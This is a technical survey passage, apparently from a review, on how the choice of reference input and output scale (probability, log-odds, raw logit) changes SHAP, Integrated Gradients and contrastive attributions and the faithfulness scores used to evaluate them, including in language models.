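According to the SHAP software library's documentation, its explainers differ on this point. KernelExplainer has a "link" setting, which by default leaves the output unchanged. With the logit link, it computes expectations in probability units and then expresses the scores in log-odds, so it would return 1.16 and 1.54 in the example. To get 2.00 and 1.50, the user has to supply a model function that already outputs log-odds and keep the default link.

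ExactExplainer, which enumerates the coalitions instead of sampling them, has the same link setting as KernelExplainer but adds a correction. Averaging probabilities before applying the logit creates interactions that a plain logistic regression does not have. According to the SHAP documentation, ExactExplainer linearizes the link by default to keep such a model additive. The KernelExplainer documentation describes no such correction. The two explainers can therefore give different scores for the same model, references and link, so a paper that reports only "logit link" has not fully specified its calculation.

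For tree models, the scale can depend on the type of model. TreeExplainer explains the model's "raw" output by default. According to the SHAP documentation, this is the log-odds for a two-class model from XGBoost or LightGBM, two popular packages for boosted trees, but a probability for a random forest from scikit-learn. If a study uses the default settings to compare the top features of a boosted model and a random forest, the two sets of scores are therefore on different scales. The user can ask for probabilities, but only with interventional averaging. According to its guide, *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations)*, the PiML toolbox uses the predicted probability for two-class models, so the same boosted classifier can get log-odds scores from one toolbox and probability scores from the other.

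### How often the scales disagree

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how much Shapley values for the log-odds and the probability disagree in a simple model, a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. In log-odds, each feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from the mean. They simulated a million cases for each of several settings and compared the two sets of scores. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of each feature's contribution to the log-odds.

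| Average log-odds | Spread of the two features | Sign differs | Most important feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 3.53% |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 10.71% | 5.53% |
| 0 | 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 6.95% |

With one reference, a model like this could not produce a change of sign between scales. The disagreements arise because the model's outputs are averaged on a different scale each time. If the average log-odds are 1, most cases lie where the probability curve flattens towards 1, so falling below the average lowers the probability more than rising equally far above it raises it. Learning a feature's value removes part of the spread and so raises the expected probability, even when that value is exactly average. With spreads of 2 and 1, the formulas that Kumar and Chandran derive give a case with both features at their averages scores of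 0 and 0 in log-odds but about +0.07 and +0.02 in probability. A feature slightly below its mean will therefore have a negative score in log-odds and a positive one in probability.

Their example for the most important feature is a bank that accepts applicants above a cut-off. Two features have the same coefficient, and an applicant is 0.1 above the mean on both, so their log-odds scores are equal. One feature varies widely among applicants and the other hardly at all. Learning the value of the variable feature nearly determines the decision, because the stable one is unlikely to overturn it, while learning the stable feature's value reveals little about the decision. The variable feature therefore has the higher score in probability. The effect persists in averages over the whole population, where a feature whose average absolute score is 5 times the other's in log-odds can have 6.4 times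 the other's in probability.

The percentages don't estimate rates for real models, because the data are simulated, there are only two features, and a spread of 200 in log-odds would be absurd in practice. But the table does show how the choices of references and output scale interact. When the references differ little in log-odds, the probability curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, and the scales agree. Comparing an older man with other older men instead of the whole population will often narrow that range, so the choice of output scale matters less.

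In Chen and colleagues' summary plots for a mortality model on real health data, the order of the important features differs between log-odds and probability, which they attribute to the curved relation between the two. But they obtained the probability scores by rescaling the log-odds scores from TreeSHAP, not by computing them from scratch. Their rescaling rule multiplies all the scores for one reference by the same number, the change in probability divided by the change in log-odds.

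This shortcut cannot reorder features when there is only one reference. In the three-word game, it turns 1.29, 0.67 and 3.33 into 0.120, 0.063 and 0.312, so A still scores higher than B, although B has the higher exact probability score. With more than one reference, each has its own factor, so averaging can change the order. For the logistic model with two references, the shortcut gives 0.197 for a and 0.240 for b, close to the exact values of 0.186 and 0.251. The plots are therefore good evidence that the scale affects rankings on real data, but they probably don't show the reversals caused by interactions within the model.

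### Evidence, risk and decisions

The usual argument for log-odds is that independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. By Bayes' rule, each piece multiplies the odds, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. In Sudjianto and Burakov's example, applicants with a certain record have a 10 percent risk of default, and learning how they use their credit cards raises it to 20 percent. The odds grow by a factor of 2.25, which adds 0.81 to the log-odds. A rise from 50 to 69 percent would reflect the same amount of evidence, although it is nearly twice as large in probability.

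The clearest case is naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent once the class is known. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, use an exact formula for a two-class version that also gives each feature m a weight w(m):

φ(m) = w(m) × [ L(m) − average of L(m) over the reference population ]

Here L(m) is the logarithm of the ratio of the feature value's probability in one class to its probability in the other. The formula uses no other feature of the input, so the user can read each score on its own. If the output were measured as a probability, a word's score would depend on every other word in the text.

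But measuring evidence in log-odds still leaves open how to average. The formula for naive Bayes averages log-odds, whereas Sudjianto and Burakov average probabilities conditionally. With their averaging, a feature with weight 1 scores L(m) itself if the independence assumption is true. A value that is equally common in both classes then scores zero, as one would expect of neutral evidence. Under the naive Bayes formula it can score above or below zero, because the formula subtracts the feature's average evidence.

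Evidence also doesn't add up feature by feature when features overlap. If a credit record lists the same missed payment twice, either entry adds nothing once the other is known. Two entries can also be informative only as a pair, and then whichever comes last seems to carry all the evidence. The contributions sum to the correct total only if we reveal the features one at a time, and the Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the possible orders. Sudjianto and Burakov add that their measure is not a legal reason for refusing a loan. To find such a reason, they compare the applicant's score with those of applicants who passed, using differences in log-odds.

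People who act on a model's output usually act on a probability. A bank can add up its customers' default probabilities to get the expected number of defaults, but it cannot do this with log-odds. Chen and colleagues also say that probabilities are often easier for collaborators without technical training. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two people cannot easily tell from a coefficient how much their risk would change. Alice has a predicted risk of 0.10 and Bob has 0.25, and a risk of 0.5 or more counts as high. Both learn that a feature has the coefficient 1.61, so one more unit multiplies their odds by 5. That unit would raise Alice's risk to 0.357 and Bob's to 0.625, which would put Bob in the high-risk group.

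In a study with 36 participants, Dervovic and colleagues found that even skilled people could not reliably use the coefficients of small logistic models to work out what the models would do. The participants did much better with a version that replaces the probability curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. In that version, one more unit adds 0.31 to anybody's risk, which takes Alice to 0.41 and Bob to 0.56. The study is good evidence that people misread log-odds, but weaker evidence for computing Shapley values in probability. The straight-line version is a different model with different outputs, and the tasks concerned the effect of a future change in a feature, whereas a Shapley value on either scale describes the difference from the references.

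The log-probability of the correct answer can be more useful than either scale for finding faults in a model, because its negative is the loss that many classifiers are trained to reduce. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on health surveys from 1999 to 2008, then changed body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of the later data. The scores for the model's output kept roughly their usual shape, and the error would have been hard to spot without knowing which surveys to look at. The error was visible in the scores for the loss among people who had died, because the inflated weights had led to many wrong predictions for them. It was not clearly visible among survivors, because a higher weight made the model more confident of the right answer.

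Kumar and Chandran recommend matching the scale to the use, and they include a third output, the decision itself, which is 1 above a cut-off and 0 below it. This is an extreme case of a curved transform. In the three-word game with a cut-off of 0.60, B and C score 0.5 each and A scores 0, because B or C alone is enough to pass and A never changes the decision. With a cut-off of 0.97, A and C are both needed, so they score 0.5 each and B scores 0.

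Every increasing scale is in effect a weighted sum of such cut-offs, and by additivity its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of the scores for the decisions. Probability gives all cut-offs equal weight. Log-odds give a cut-off t the weight 1 / (t (1 − t)), which is 4 at 0.50 and 34 at 0.97. B beats A for cut-offs between 0.55 and 0.65, A beats B between 0.95 and 0.99, and they tie at all others. The order of A and B therefore depends on how much the analyst cares about the upper range compared with the middle. Some faithfulness tests score attributions on both scales, but a lender with one cut-off can compute the scores for that decision directly. However, those scores jump at the cut-off, so two applicants with almost identical records, one just above it and one just below, can get very different explanations.

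## Reference and scale in gradient attributions for language models

Shapley values take a lot of computation for a prompt of several hundred tokens, even with sampling. Gradients take much less because one backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the output with respect to every token's embedding. Researchers who use gradients to explain language models still have to choose an output scale and, for some methods, a reference.

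Integrated Gradients needs both a reference input and a scale for the output f. For text, its path runs from reference embeddings e′ at α = 0 to the prompt's real embeddings e at α = 1. A token's score is the sum of the scores for its embedding dimensions. The scores of all tokens add up to f(e) − f(e′), a property called completeness, because their integrands sum to the rate at which f changes with α. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, so in practice the scores' total differs from f(e) − f(e′) by some residual.

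### What can stand for an absent word

Text has no obvious equivalent of the black image that can serve as a reference input for pictures, so researchers use a vector of zeros, the embedding of the padding token, or that of the end-of-sequence token.

A vector of zeros is not normally the embedding of any token, and what it represents depends on where the embedding space has its origin. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) showed this problem with images of handwritten digits. Two networks computed the same function of the image, but one took pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the other from −1 (black) to 0 (white). Integrated Gradients gave them different attributions with a zero reference, which represented black for the first network and white for the second. The attributions agreed when the reference was a black image. Similarly, a language model could be changed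 to add a constant vector to every embedding and subtract it in the next step. Its outputs would stay the same, but a zero reference would then represent a different input.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, examined gradients along the path from zero. In their example, LLaMA-3.2 predicts whether a person is "liberal", and the gradient at the real input points to the word "Columbia". Integrated Gradients gave far more weight to the earliest tokens. At α = 0.01, where the input is almost zero, the gradients were large and fell off roughly exponentially with position. Liu and colleagues blame attention sinks, which are early tokens that attract attention whatever their content. At intermediate values of α, the top token was often a function word such as "and". Their preference for "Columbia" is a judgement of plausibility, but even without it there is a problem, because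 much of the integral came from inputs unlike any text the model had been trained on.

Padding tokens fill short texts up to a common length, and a mask usually hides them from the model, so an unmasked one may be as unfamiliar as a vector of zeros. The end-of-sequence token does occur in training, but it marks the end of a text, so replacing a ten-word question with ten of these tokens gives the model ten endings. Liu and colleagues avoid end-of-sequence tokens as fillers in a removal test because they can act as attention sinks. However, Qwen2.5 models use the same token for padding and for ending a sequence, so the padding filler for those models is still an end-of-sequence token.

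An unclear reference can make a result harder to interpret. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answer and its written explanation depend on the same input tokens. They used LIME with padding as the reference, and Integrated Gradients with what they call an "embedding baseline". They then trained models to make the tokens behind the answer and the explanation agree better. The improvement carried over to new subject areas but not from one attribution method to the other, and they concluded that the methods capture different notions of relevance. If the embedding baseline was not the padding embedding, the methods also used different references, which could partly explain why the improvement did not carry over between them.

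### A gradient at one point and along a path

Let p be the target's probability and g an increasing function, such as the logarithm. By the chain rule,

∂g(p) / ∂e = g′(p) × ∂p / ∂e

At a single input, g′(p) is one positive number, equal to 1/p for the log-probability and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log-odds. It multiplies every derivative equally, so the gradient ranks tokens in the same order on all three scales. The order is also the same if the analyst multiplies each derivative by the embedding or takes the length of each token's gradient vector.

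In Integrated Gradients, the factor is inside the integral:

IG(i) on scale g = Σ (e(i,d) − e′(i,d)) × ∫ g′(p(α)) × ∂p/∂e(i,d) dα

where the sum runs over the dimensions d of token i's embedding, and p(α) is the probability at position α on the path. The factor now changes from point to point and determines how much each part of the path counts. On the log-probability scale, a point where the probability is 0.001 has a weight of 1,000, and a point where it is 0.9 has a weight of 1.1.

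Suppose that along the path, word A alone raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.1, and then word B alone raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 (the numbers are invented). The scores are:

| Method | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, probability | 0.099 | 0.800 |
| Integrated Gradients, log-probability | 4.61 | 2.20 |
| Integrated Gradients, log-odds | 4.71 | 4.39 |
| Gradient at the full input, any of these scales | 0 | above 0 |

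Changing the output scale keeps the order of two words' scores if one word contributes at least as much as the other at every point of the path. In a logistic regression, the ratio between two features' contributions is constant along the path, so Integrated Gradients gives proportional scores on every scale. Shapley values offer a weaker guarantee. For the three features that contribute +2, −2.1 and +2 in log-odds, the Shapley values in probability rank the negative feature last by absolute size, while Integrated Gradients gives +0.389, −0.409 and +0.389, which keeps it first.

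*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows the difference on one photograph. Grad-CAM, which takes gradients at a single input, produced almost the same heat map for the probability and the log-probability. RSI Grad-CAM, which accumulates gradients along a path, produced visibly different maps. In most of the paper's other trials, the two scales gave similar maps with either method. We therefore know from the derivation that changing the scale can reorder features under a path method, but not how often it will.

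Some methods use a reference and still avoid this reordering. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model once on the real prompt and once with end-of-sequence tokens in place of the words to be explained. In the backward pass, it replaces each derivative with the change in an operation's output between the two runs, divided by the change in its input. For a final transform g, that quotient is a single number, (g(p) − g(p′)) / (p − p′), where p and p′ are the response's probabilities in the first and second runs. This number multiplies every token's score, so under these rules the response's probability and log-probability rank the tokens in the same order.

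When an answer has several tokens, summing the gradients of their probabilities can rank input features differently from summing the gradients of their log-probabilities, even if all the gradients are taken at one point. Taking the log multiplies each token's gradient by 1/p, where p is that token's own probability.

### Why the raw logit is a different quantity

The raw logit is not an increasing function of the probability, so the argument for single-point gradients does not cover it. The gradient of the log-probability of class c is

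∂ log p(c) = ∂z(c) − Σ p(k) × ∂z(k)

with the sum over all classes k. The gradient of the raw logit consists of the first term alone. It ignores whatever a word does to the competing classes.

Suppose a two-class classifier has logits 3a + b and 2a − b, so the log-odds of the first class are a + 2b. For the input a = b = 1 and a reference of zero, feature a scores higher than feature b on the first class's raw logit (3 against 1), but b scores higher on the log-odds (2 against 1). Adding b − 2a to both logits changes them to a + 2b and 0. All probabilities stay the same for every input, but b now scores higher on the raw logit too.

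Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state that adding any single function of the input to all the logits leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged but can give the raw logit any gradient. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to attack an image classifier, adding to every logit a term that depends on one corner of the network's last pooling layer. Grad-CAM on the raw logit then fails to locate the football in a photograph, while the heat map computed from the probability does not change.

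Nobody has tampered with most models, and in practice their raw-logit gradients often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret tried to explain this by reading a logit as the logarithm of an unnormalized density, which measures how typical the input is of a class. When they trained image classifiers so that this density fitted the data better, the gradients became more structured and more explanatory, and making the fit worse had the opposite effect. A raw-logit attribution may therefore describe what is typical of a class according to the network, which can differ from what distinguishes that class from other classes. Lerma and Lucas add that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities near an input but very different raw-logit gradients.

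There are still practical reasons to use logits. The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, so at a probability of 0.999 it is about a thousand times smaller. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes logits for this reason, and because errors introduced at the softmax would spread through the entire network. The contributions of a transformer's layers also add up in logits but not in probabilities. Duc Anh Nguyen (2026) addresses this in *IG-Lens* by integrating along a path through the layers with the softmax included, so that the layers' scores sum to the change in probability.

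Lerma and Lucas recommend the raw logit for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients and the probability for path methods, which also pass through points where the probability is still changing. The log-odds would often be a better choice than the raw logit for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. The gradient of the log-odds is ∂z(c) minus an average of the other logits' gradients, weighted by each one's share of the remaining probability. It has no factor that shrinks as the model becomes confident, and adding the same function to every logit doesn't change it.

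One experiment on image classifiers supports using the probability for path methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) normally explains the probability. When it explained the raw logit instead, its DiffID score (the insertion score minus the deletion score) fell in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, by 0.129 on average. The ranking of the competing methods did not change. If DiffID is computed from the probability, as insertion and deletion scores usually are, part of the fall may have occurred because the attributions explained the logit while the test measured the probability.

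For language models, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) proposes a different method, UNPACK, which subtracts the average logit of the whole vocabulary from the target's logit. This removes anything added to all logits equally. But the average gives every token the same weight, so a token the model would never produce in that context counts as much as the second most likely one. The log-probability instead weights each token by its probability.

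### Contrastive attribution

Subtracting the logit of one chosen rival also removes the common term. The difference z(a) − z(b) equals log(p(a) / p(b)), so the probabilities determine it. Explaining this difference is called contrastive attribution, and the rival is often called the foil. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) credits the approach to Yin and Neubig and defines it as the target's attribution minus the foil's. For Integrated Gradients, subtracting the attributions gives the same result as explaining the difference directly. For a method based on the length of a gradient vector, the gradients have to be subtracted before taking the length.

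Which words explain a prediction depends on the foil it is compared with. After "The capital of France is", one would expect "France" to explain why a model prefers "Paris" to "Berlin", and "capital" to explain why it prefers "Paris" to "Lyon". A word that raises the probability of "Paris" and "Lyon" by the same factor, however large, gets no credit in the second comparison.

A suitable foil can also be hard to find. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain a language model's mistake by attributing the difference between the logit of the wrong token and that of a correct one. They required that substituting the correct token put the model back on course, and that the wrong token's logit be higher by more than 1, which makes that token at least 2.7 times as probable. Contrastive attribution is well suited to errors that depend on one token, but only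 17 to 41 percent of failures, depending on the benchmark, met these conditions.

### The Attribution Contract

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Giang Nguyen (2026) measured how much these choices matter in a language model. An attribution contract specifies the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output in question, the process that generates it, and which features can receive credit. Most of the experiments use OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The model answered 120 questions from Natural Questions Open in at most 16 tokens each, and Nguyen explained the answers using Integrated Gradients with a reference of zeros.

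The table compares rankings of the prompt tokens when only one choice changes. A Spearman rank correlation of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no relation.

| What changed | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Raw logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Generated tokens eligible or held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |

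The lowest correlation is between log-probability and probability, which are two scales for the same quantity. A gradient taken at the real input would have ranked the tokens identically on both scales, but with Integrated Gradients the two top-five lists shared only about two tokens on average.

Some of that disagreement may be numerical error. When Nguyen checked completeness on 60 of the questions, the typical residual was 56 percent of the change in output with 20 integration steps, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200. Nguyen does not say how many steps were used for the rank correlations. Errors of this size could lower the correlation even between two calculations of the same score. Repeating one of the scores with different numbers of steps would show how much of the gap between the correlations and 1 comes from the scale rather than from numerical error.

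The residual came mainly from the choice of subnetworks. As α changes, the model can switch a token abruptly from one subnetwork to another, which makes the output jump. The gradient does not reflect this jump, so the integral leaves it out. When Nguyen froze the subnetworks selected for the real input, the typical residual fell to 37 percent with 50 steps and 17 percent with 200. Freezing reduced the residual for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200. The same code satisfied completeness almost exactly on a linear model, so a programming error is unlikely. For Steerling-8B, a model that fills in masked tokens in an order determined during generation, the residual mostly shrank as the steps increased, to 13 percent with 2,048 steps in one version.

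The last row of the table concerns eligible tokens. A language model predicts each token partly from its own earlier output, so those earlier tokens can also receive credit. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", but someone who asks which English word "noir" came from wants the answer "black". Across the 120 questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 percent of the absolute attribution, the question 25 percent and the system prompt 10 percent. The other 36 percent went to formatting tokens, much of it to the token that opens the text. The opening token's large share is consistent with what Liu and colleagues found near a reference of zeros, although neither study tested a different reference on the same prompts.

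Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such scores that the prompt mattered little. Suppose a model invents a fact in a summary, and most of the credit goes to the words it wrote just before. A passage in the source document may still have caused the error. To look for such a passage, the analyst should hold the earlier output fixed and divide the credit among the words of the document.

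Nguyen holds the earlier output fixed by setting the reference embeddings of its tokens equal to their real embeddings, so these tokens stay constant along the path and score zero. The comparison therefore also tests the choice of reference. One path starts from a blank input, and the other starts from a blank prompt followed by the real earlier output. The rank correlation of 0.63 measures how much this difference changes the ranking of the prompt tokens.

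The rankings still carried some information despite a large residual. In deletion and insertion tests on 12 positions, the attributions beat random orders for 91 percent of the target tokens under deletion and 78 percent under insertion. The rank correlation between the residual and the margin over random order was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion, so completeness is a weak predictor of whether a ranking will pass. But beating a random order is easy, and two rankings that agree as little as those in the table could both do it. Nguyen does not report separate test results for the three scores, so the experiment does not establish which gives the most faithful ranking.

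Nguyen lists further limits. The 120 questions are a small part of a set of 3,610, the answers are short, and every result uses Integrated Gradients. The two main models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the results do not establish that the contrast between their residuals comes from how they generate text. The contract also does not determine which question an analyst should ask.

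### What recent methods explain

Methods published in 2026, including those described above, differ in both reference and scale. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability when one prompt token is unknown. It computes the second probability by averaging over every token that could stand in that position, weighted by the probability the model assigns it in context, and reports the logarithm of the ratio. In Shapley-value terms, this is a conditional reference for one feature at a time, with the averaging done in probability before the logarithm.

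| Source | Method | Attributed quantity | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Integrated Gradients, main setting | Raw logit of the generated token | Zero embeddings |
| Liu and colleagues | Semantic Scope | Raw logit of the target token | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Fisher Scope | The whole distribution over next tokens | None |
| Chen, Plaat and van Stein | UNPACK | Target's logit minus the vocabulary average | None |
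| Tan and colleagues | AttnLRP, a backward propagation method | Wrong token's logit minus a correct token's | None stated |
| Liang and colleagues | DeltaTrace | Log-probability of the whole response | End-of-sequence embeddings |
| Shilpika and colleagues | Probabilistic attribution score | Log-probability of the whole response | Likely alternatives to each token |

No two rows match in both of the last two columns. The methods' descriptions can also hide the differences. Liu and colleagues say Semantic Scope finds the tokens behind the target's predicted probability, but they differentiate the target's raw logit, so a term added equally to all logits can change the scores without changing the probability. Fisher Scope is not affected, because it is based on the change in the model's final hidden state that would alter the probabilities most.

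These differences also affect comparisons between methods. Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods by replacing the top-ranked words with end-of-sequence tokens and measuring the log-probability of the whole response. DeltaTrace uses the same reference and output quantity. It had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B. One of the other methods, Information Flow Routes, produces scores that don't depend on the target. DeltaTrace also did best at finding facts planted in long texts. That result doesn't rely on the replacement tokens, so sharing a reference and output quantity with the deletion test probably doesn't explain its whole advantage.

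## When the output scale changes a faithfulness score

A removal test can use a different output scale from the attribution it evaluates. For example, a researcher can compute Shapley values in log-odds and then measure comprehensiveness in probability. Changing only the test's scale changes the explanations' scores but not the explanations themselves. In the simplest case, this change cannot affect which of two explanations scores higher.

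### One input and one number of removed features

Suppose methods M and N each pick out k words of the same text. The model gives its predicted class the probability p on the full text, q(M) after M's words are removed, and q(N) after N's words are removed. On an output scale g, the two comprehensiveness scores are

comp(M) = g(p) − g(q(M))

comp(N) = g(p) − g(q(N))

and subtracting them gives

comp(M) − comp(N) = g(q(N)) − g(q(M))

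The starting output cancels in the difference between the two scores, so if g is increasing, the difference is positive exactly when q(M) is lower than q(N). The method that leaves the lower probability therefore scores better on every increasing scale, including probability, log-probability and log-odds. The same is true of sufficiency, except that the method whose words keep the higher probability scores better, and of any single step of a deletion or insertion curve.

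Some disagreements between tests cannot come from the output scale. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and an output of 20 on the full input. Removing the top two features of one attribution leaves an output of 5, and keeping only those two gives 7. For a second attribution, the corresponding outputs are 1 and 6. The second attribution scores better on comprehensiveness, and the first scores better on sufficiency. Both tests use one input and two features, so they would still disagree if the outputs were converted to any other increasing scale.

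### Averages over inputs and removal steps

Papers report averages over many inputs, and averaging removes the protection. Here is a case with two inputs (the numbers are invented):

| | Full input | Left by M | Left by N | Drop in probability, M | Drop in probability, N | Drop in log-odds, M | Drop in log-odds, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.049 | 0.009 | 3.96 | 2.31 |
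| Input 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| **Mean** | | | | 0.0745 | 0.1045 | 2.20 | 1.58 |

N scores better overall in probability, and M scores better overall in log-odds. M is better on input 1 and N is better on input 2 on both scales, but the scale changes how much each input counts. M's lead on input 1 is 0.04 in probability and 1.65 in log-odds, while N's lead on input 2 is 0.10 in probability and 0.41 in log-odds.

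The starting outputs of 0.999 and 0.70 cancel for each input when the two methods are compared, so this reversal depends only on the outputs left after removal. If each method's remaining outputs are sorted from lowest to highest and M's list is at or below N's at every position, M's average comprehensiveness is at least as high as N's on every increasing scale. When the lists cross, as they do here (0.60, 0.95 for M and 0.50, 0.99 for N), M scores higher on some increasing scales and N on others.

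Averaging over removal steps has the same effect within a single input. In the earlier game with three words, the full text has a probability of 0.995. One explanation ranks the words A, C, B, so removing one word leaves 0.95 and removing two leaves 0.65. Another ranks them B, C, A and leaves 0.99 and 0.55. Averaged over the two steps, the drop in probability is 0.195 for the first explanation and 0.225 for the second, so the second scores higher. In log-odds, the average drops are 3.51 and 2.90, so the first scores higher. The ERASER version of comprehensiveness averages over five cut-offs, and deletion averages over every step, so the output scale can change which explanation scores higher on either metric, even for one input.

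A paper's name for its scale can also mislead. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) gives a version of comprehensiveness in true log-odds. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) uses the name "log-odds" for the average of log(p after removal / p before removal), which is a change in log-probability. In the two-input example, this score is −0.10 for M and −0.17 for N. More negative is better, so it favours N, whereas true log-odds favour M.

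### Scores that use the size of a change

Some faithfulness scores depend on the scale even with one input and one removal at a time. Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), treats an attribution φ as a prediction of how far the output will move:

infidelity(φ) = average of ( φ · I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

where I is a random change to the input and low values are good. If I removes one word at a time, φ · I is that word's attribution score, and infidelity is the mean squared gap between the scores and the leave-one-out drops. In the three-word game, the drops for A, B and C are 0.045, 0.005 and 0.295 in probability, or 2.35, 0.70 and 4.45 in log-odds. The Shapley values from the same game then get these scores:

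| Attribution | Infidelity in probability | Infidelity in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values in probability (0.055, 0.085, 0.355) | 0.003 | 7.5 |
| Shapley values in log-odds (1.29, 0.67, 3.33) | 3.7 | 0.79 |

Each attribution scores best by a wide margin on its own scale. Much of the gap comes from comparing values in different units. The same problem affects completeness, which Sarpong and Commey list as both an axiom and a score. The log-odds Shapley values sum to 5.29, which is exactly the correct total in log-odds, but the correct total in probability is 0.495.

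Faithfulness correlation avoids the mismatch of units. It is the Pearson correlation, across random feature sets of a fixed size, between the output drop for each set and the sum of its attributions. Multiplying the drops or the sums by a positive constant doesn't affect the correlation, but a nonlinear transform can. With one-word sets, the leave-one-out scores in probability have a correlation of 1 with the drops in probability and 0.95 with the drops in log-odds. These values are reversed for the leave-one-out scores in log-odds, so the output scale determines which scores rate as more faithful.

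A rank correlation computed within each input does not change when the output is put on another increasing scale. Deletion rank correlation, one of six tests in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022), uses only rank orders. Leave-one-out drops within one text keep their order on every increasing scale (C, A, B in the game), so each input's correlation and the average over inputs stay the same. The correlation can change if a researcher ranks drops from different inputs in one list. For example, M's drop on input 1 is smaller than its drop on input 2 in probability (0.049 against 0.100) but larger in log-odds (3.96 against 0.44).

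The output scale can also determine which of two changes counts as larger when a test uses absolute values. The prediction gap on important features, one of the tests that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, counts a rise in the output as much as a fall. If one change to an input raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 and another lowers it to 0.75, the fall is larger in probability (0.15 against 0.09), but the rise is larger in log-odds (2.40 against 1.10).

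All of this assumes that the test keeps the same attributed quantity. Suppose one removal leaves a two-class model with logits of 3 for the target and 0 for the other class, and another leaves 2 and −3. The first removal leaves the lower target probability (0.953 against 0.993), but the second leaves the lower raw target logit. A test on the raw logit therefore ranks the two removals in the opposite order from a test on the probability, even with the same input and removal method. With more than two classes, switching from probability to logit difference can also reverse the ranking, in tests of a model's internal components as well as of its inputs.

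When a language model writes a whole passage, an attribution method needs a single number for how much the passage changes when part of the input is removed. This number can be the log-probability of the original passage or a measure of similarity between the old and new passages. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) computed attributions with each number and tested them all with three such numbers, so the method and the test sometimes used different ones. In two of the three tests, the attribution that used the same number as the test was generally the best. Attributions based on log-probability did well in all three. A method can thus gain an advantage by using the same quantity as the test.

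### An audit on both scales

Few papers report the same set of removals on two output scales. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) does so for "System 1" decision models, a new type of language model. These models return a probability for each answer on a list the user supplies, in a single forward pass and without writing text. The probabilities are often above 0.95, where probability and log-odds differ most.

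The audit covers five open-weight models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The main removal tests use the smallest, Tev1-0.8B, on 100 inputs from two tasks. One task, e-SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The other, triage, is to decide how urgently an invented emergency patient needs care. Each task has a multiple-choice question and a yes-or-no question.

Delaunay compared leave-one-out, LIME and two versions of KernelSHAP, one in probability and one in log-odds. The two versions share the same model queries, up to 512 coalitions per input, so they differ only in the transform. Delaunay measured the ERASER version of comprehensiveness on both scales with the words deleted, and also in probability with a mask placeholder in the words' place. Higher is better throughout:

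| Task and question | Removal and test scale | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP, probability | KernelSHAP, log-odds | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, multiple choice | Deletion, probability | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.658 | **0.664** | 0.195 |
| | Deletion, log-odds | 4.138 | 4.803 | 4.709 | **4.927** | 1.496 |
| | Mask, probability | 0.526 | 0.577 | 0.584 | **0.598** | 0.297 |
| e-SNLI, yes or no | Deletion, probability | 0.466 | **0.569** | 0.563 | 0.497 | 0.156 |
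| | Deletion, log-odds | 4.312 | **5.139** | 4.992 | 4.806 | 1.548 |
| | Mask, probability | 0.419 | **0.475** | 0.466 | 0.455 | 0.234 |
| Triage, multiple choice | Deletion, probability | 0.433 | **0.464** | 0.453 | 0.446 | 0.056 |
| | Deletion, log-odds | 2.557 | 2.811 | **2.868** | 2.811 | 0.354 |
| | Mask, probability | 0.385 | 0.406 | **0.426** | 0.400 | 0.111 |
| Triage, yes or no | Deletion, probability | 0.382 | **0.455** | 0.422 | 0.445 | 0.052 |
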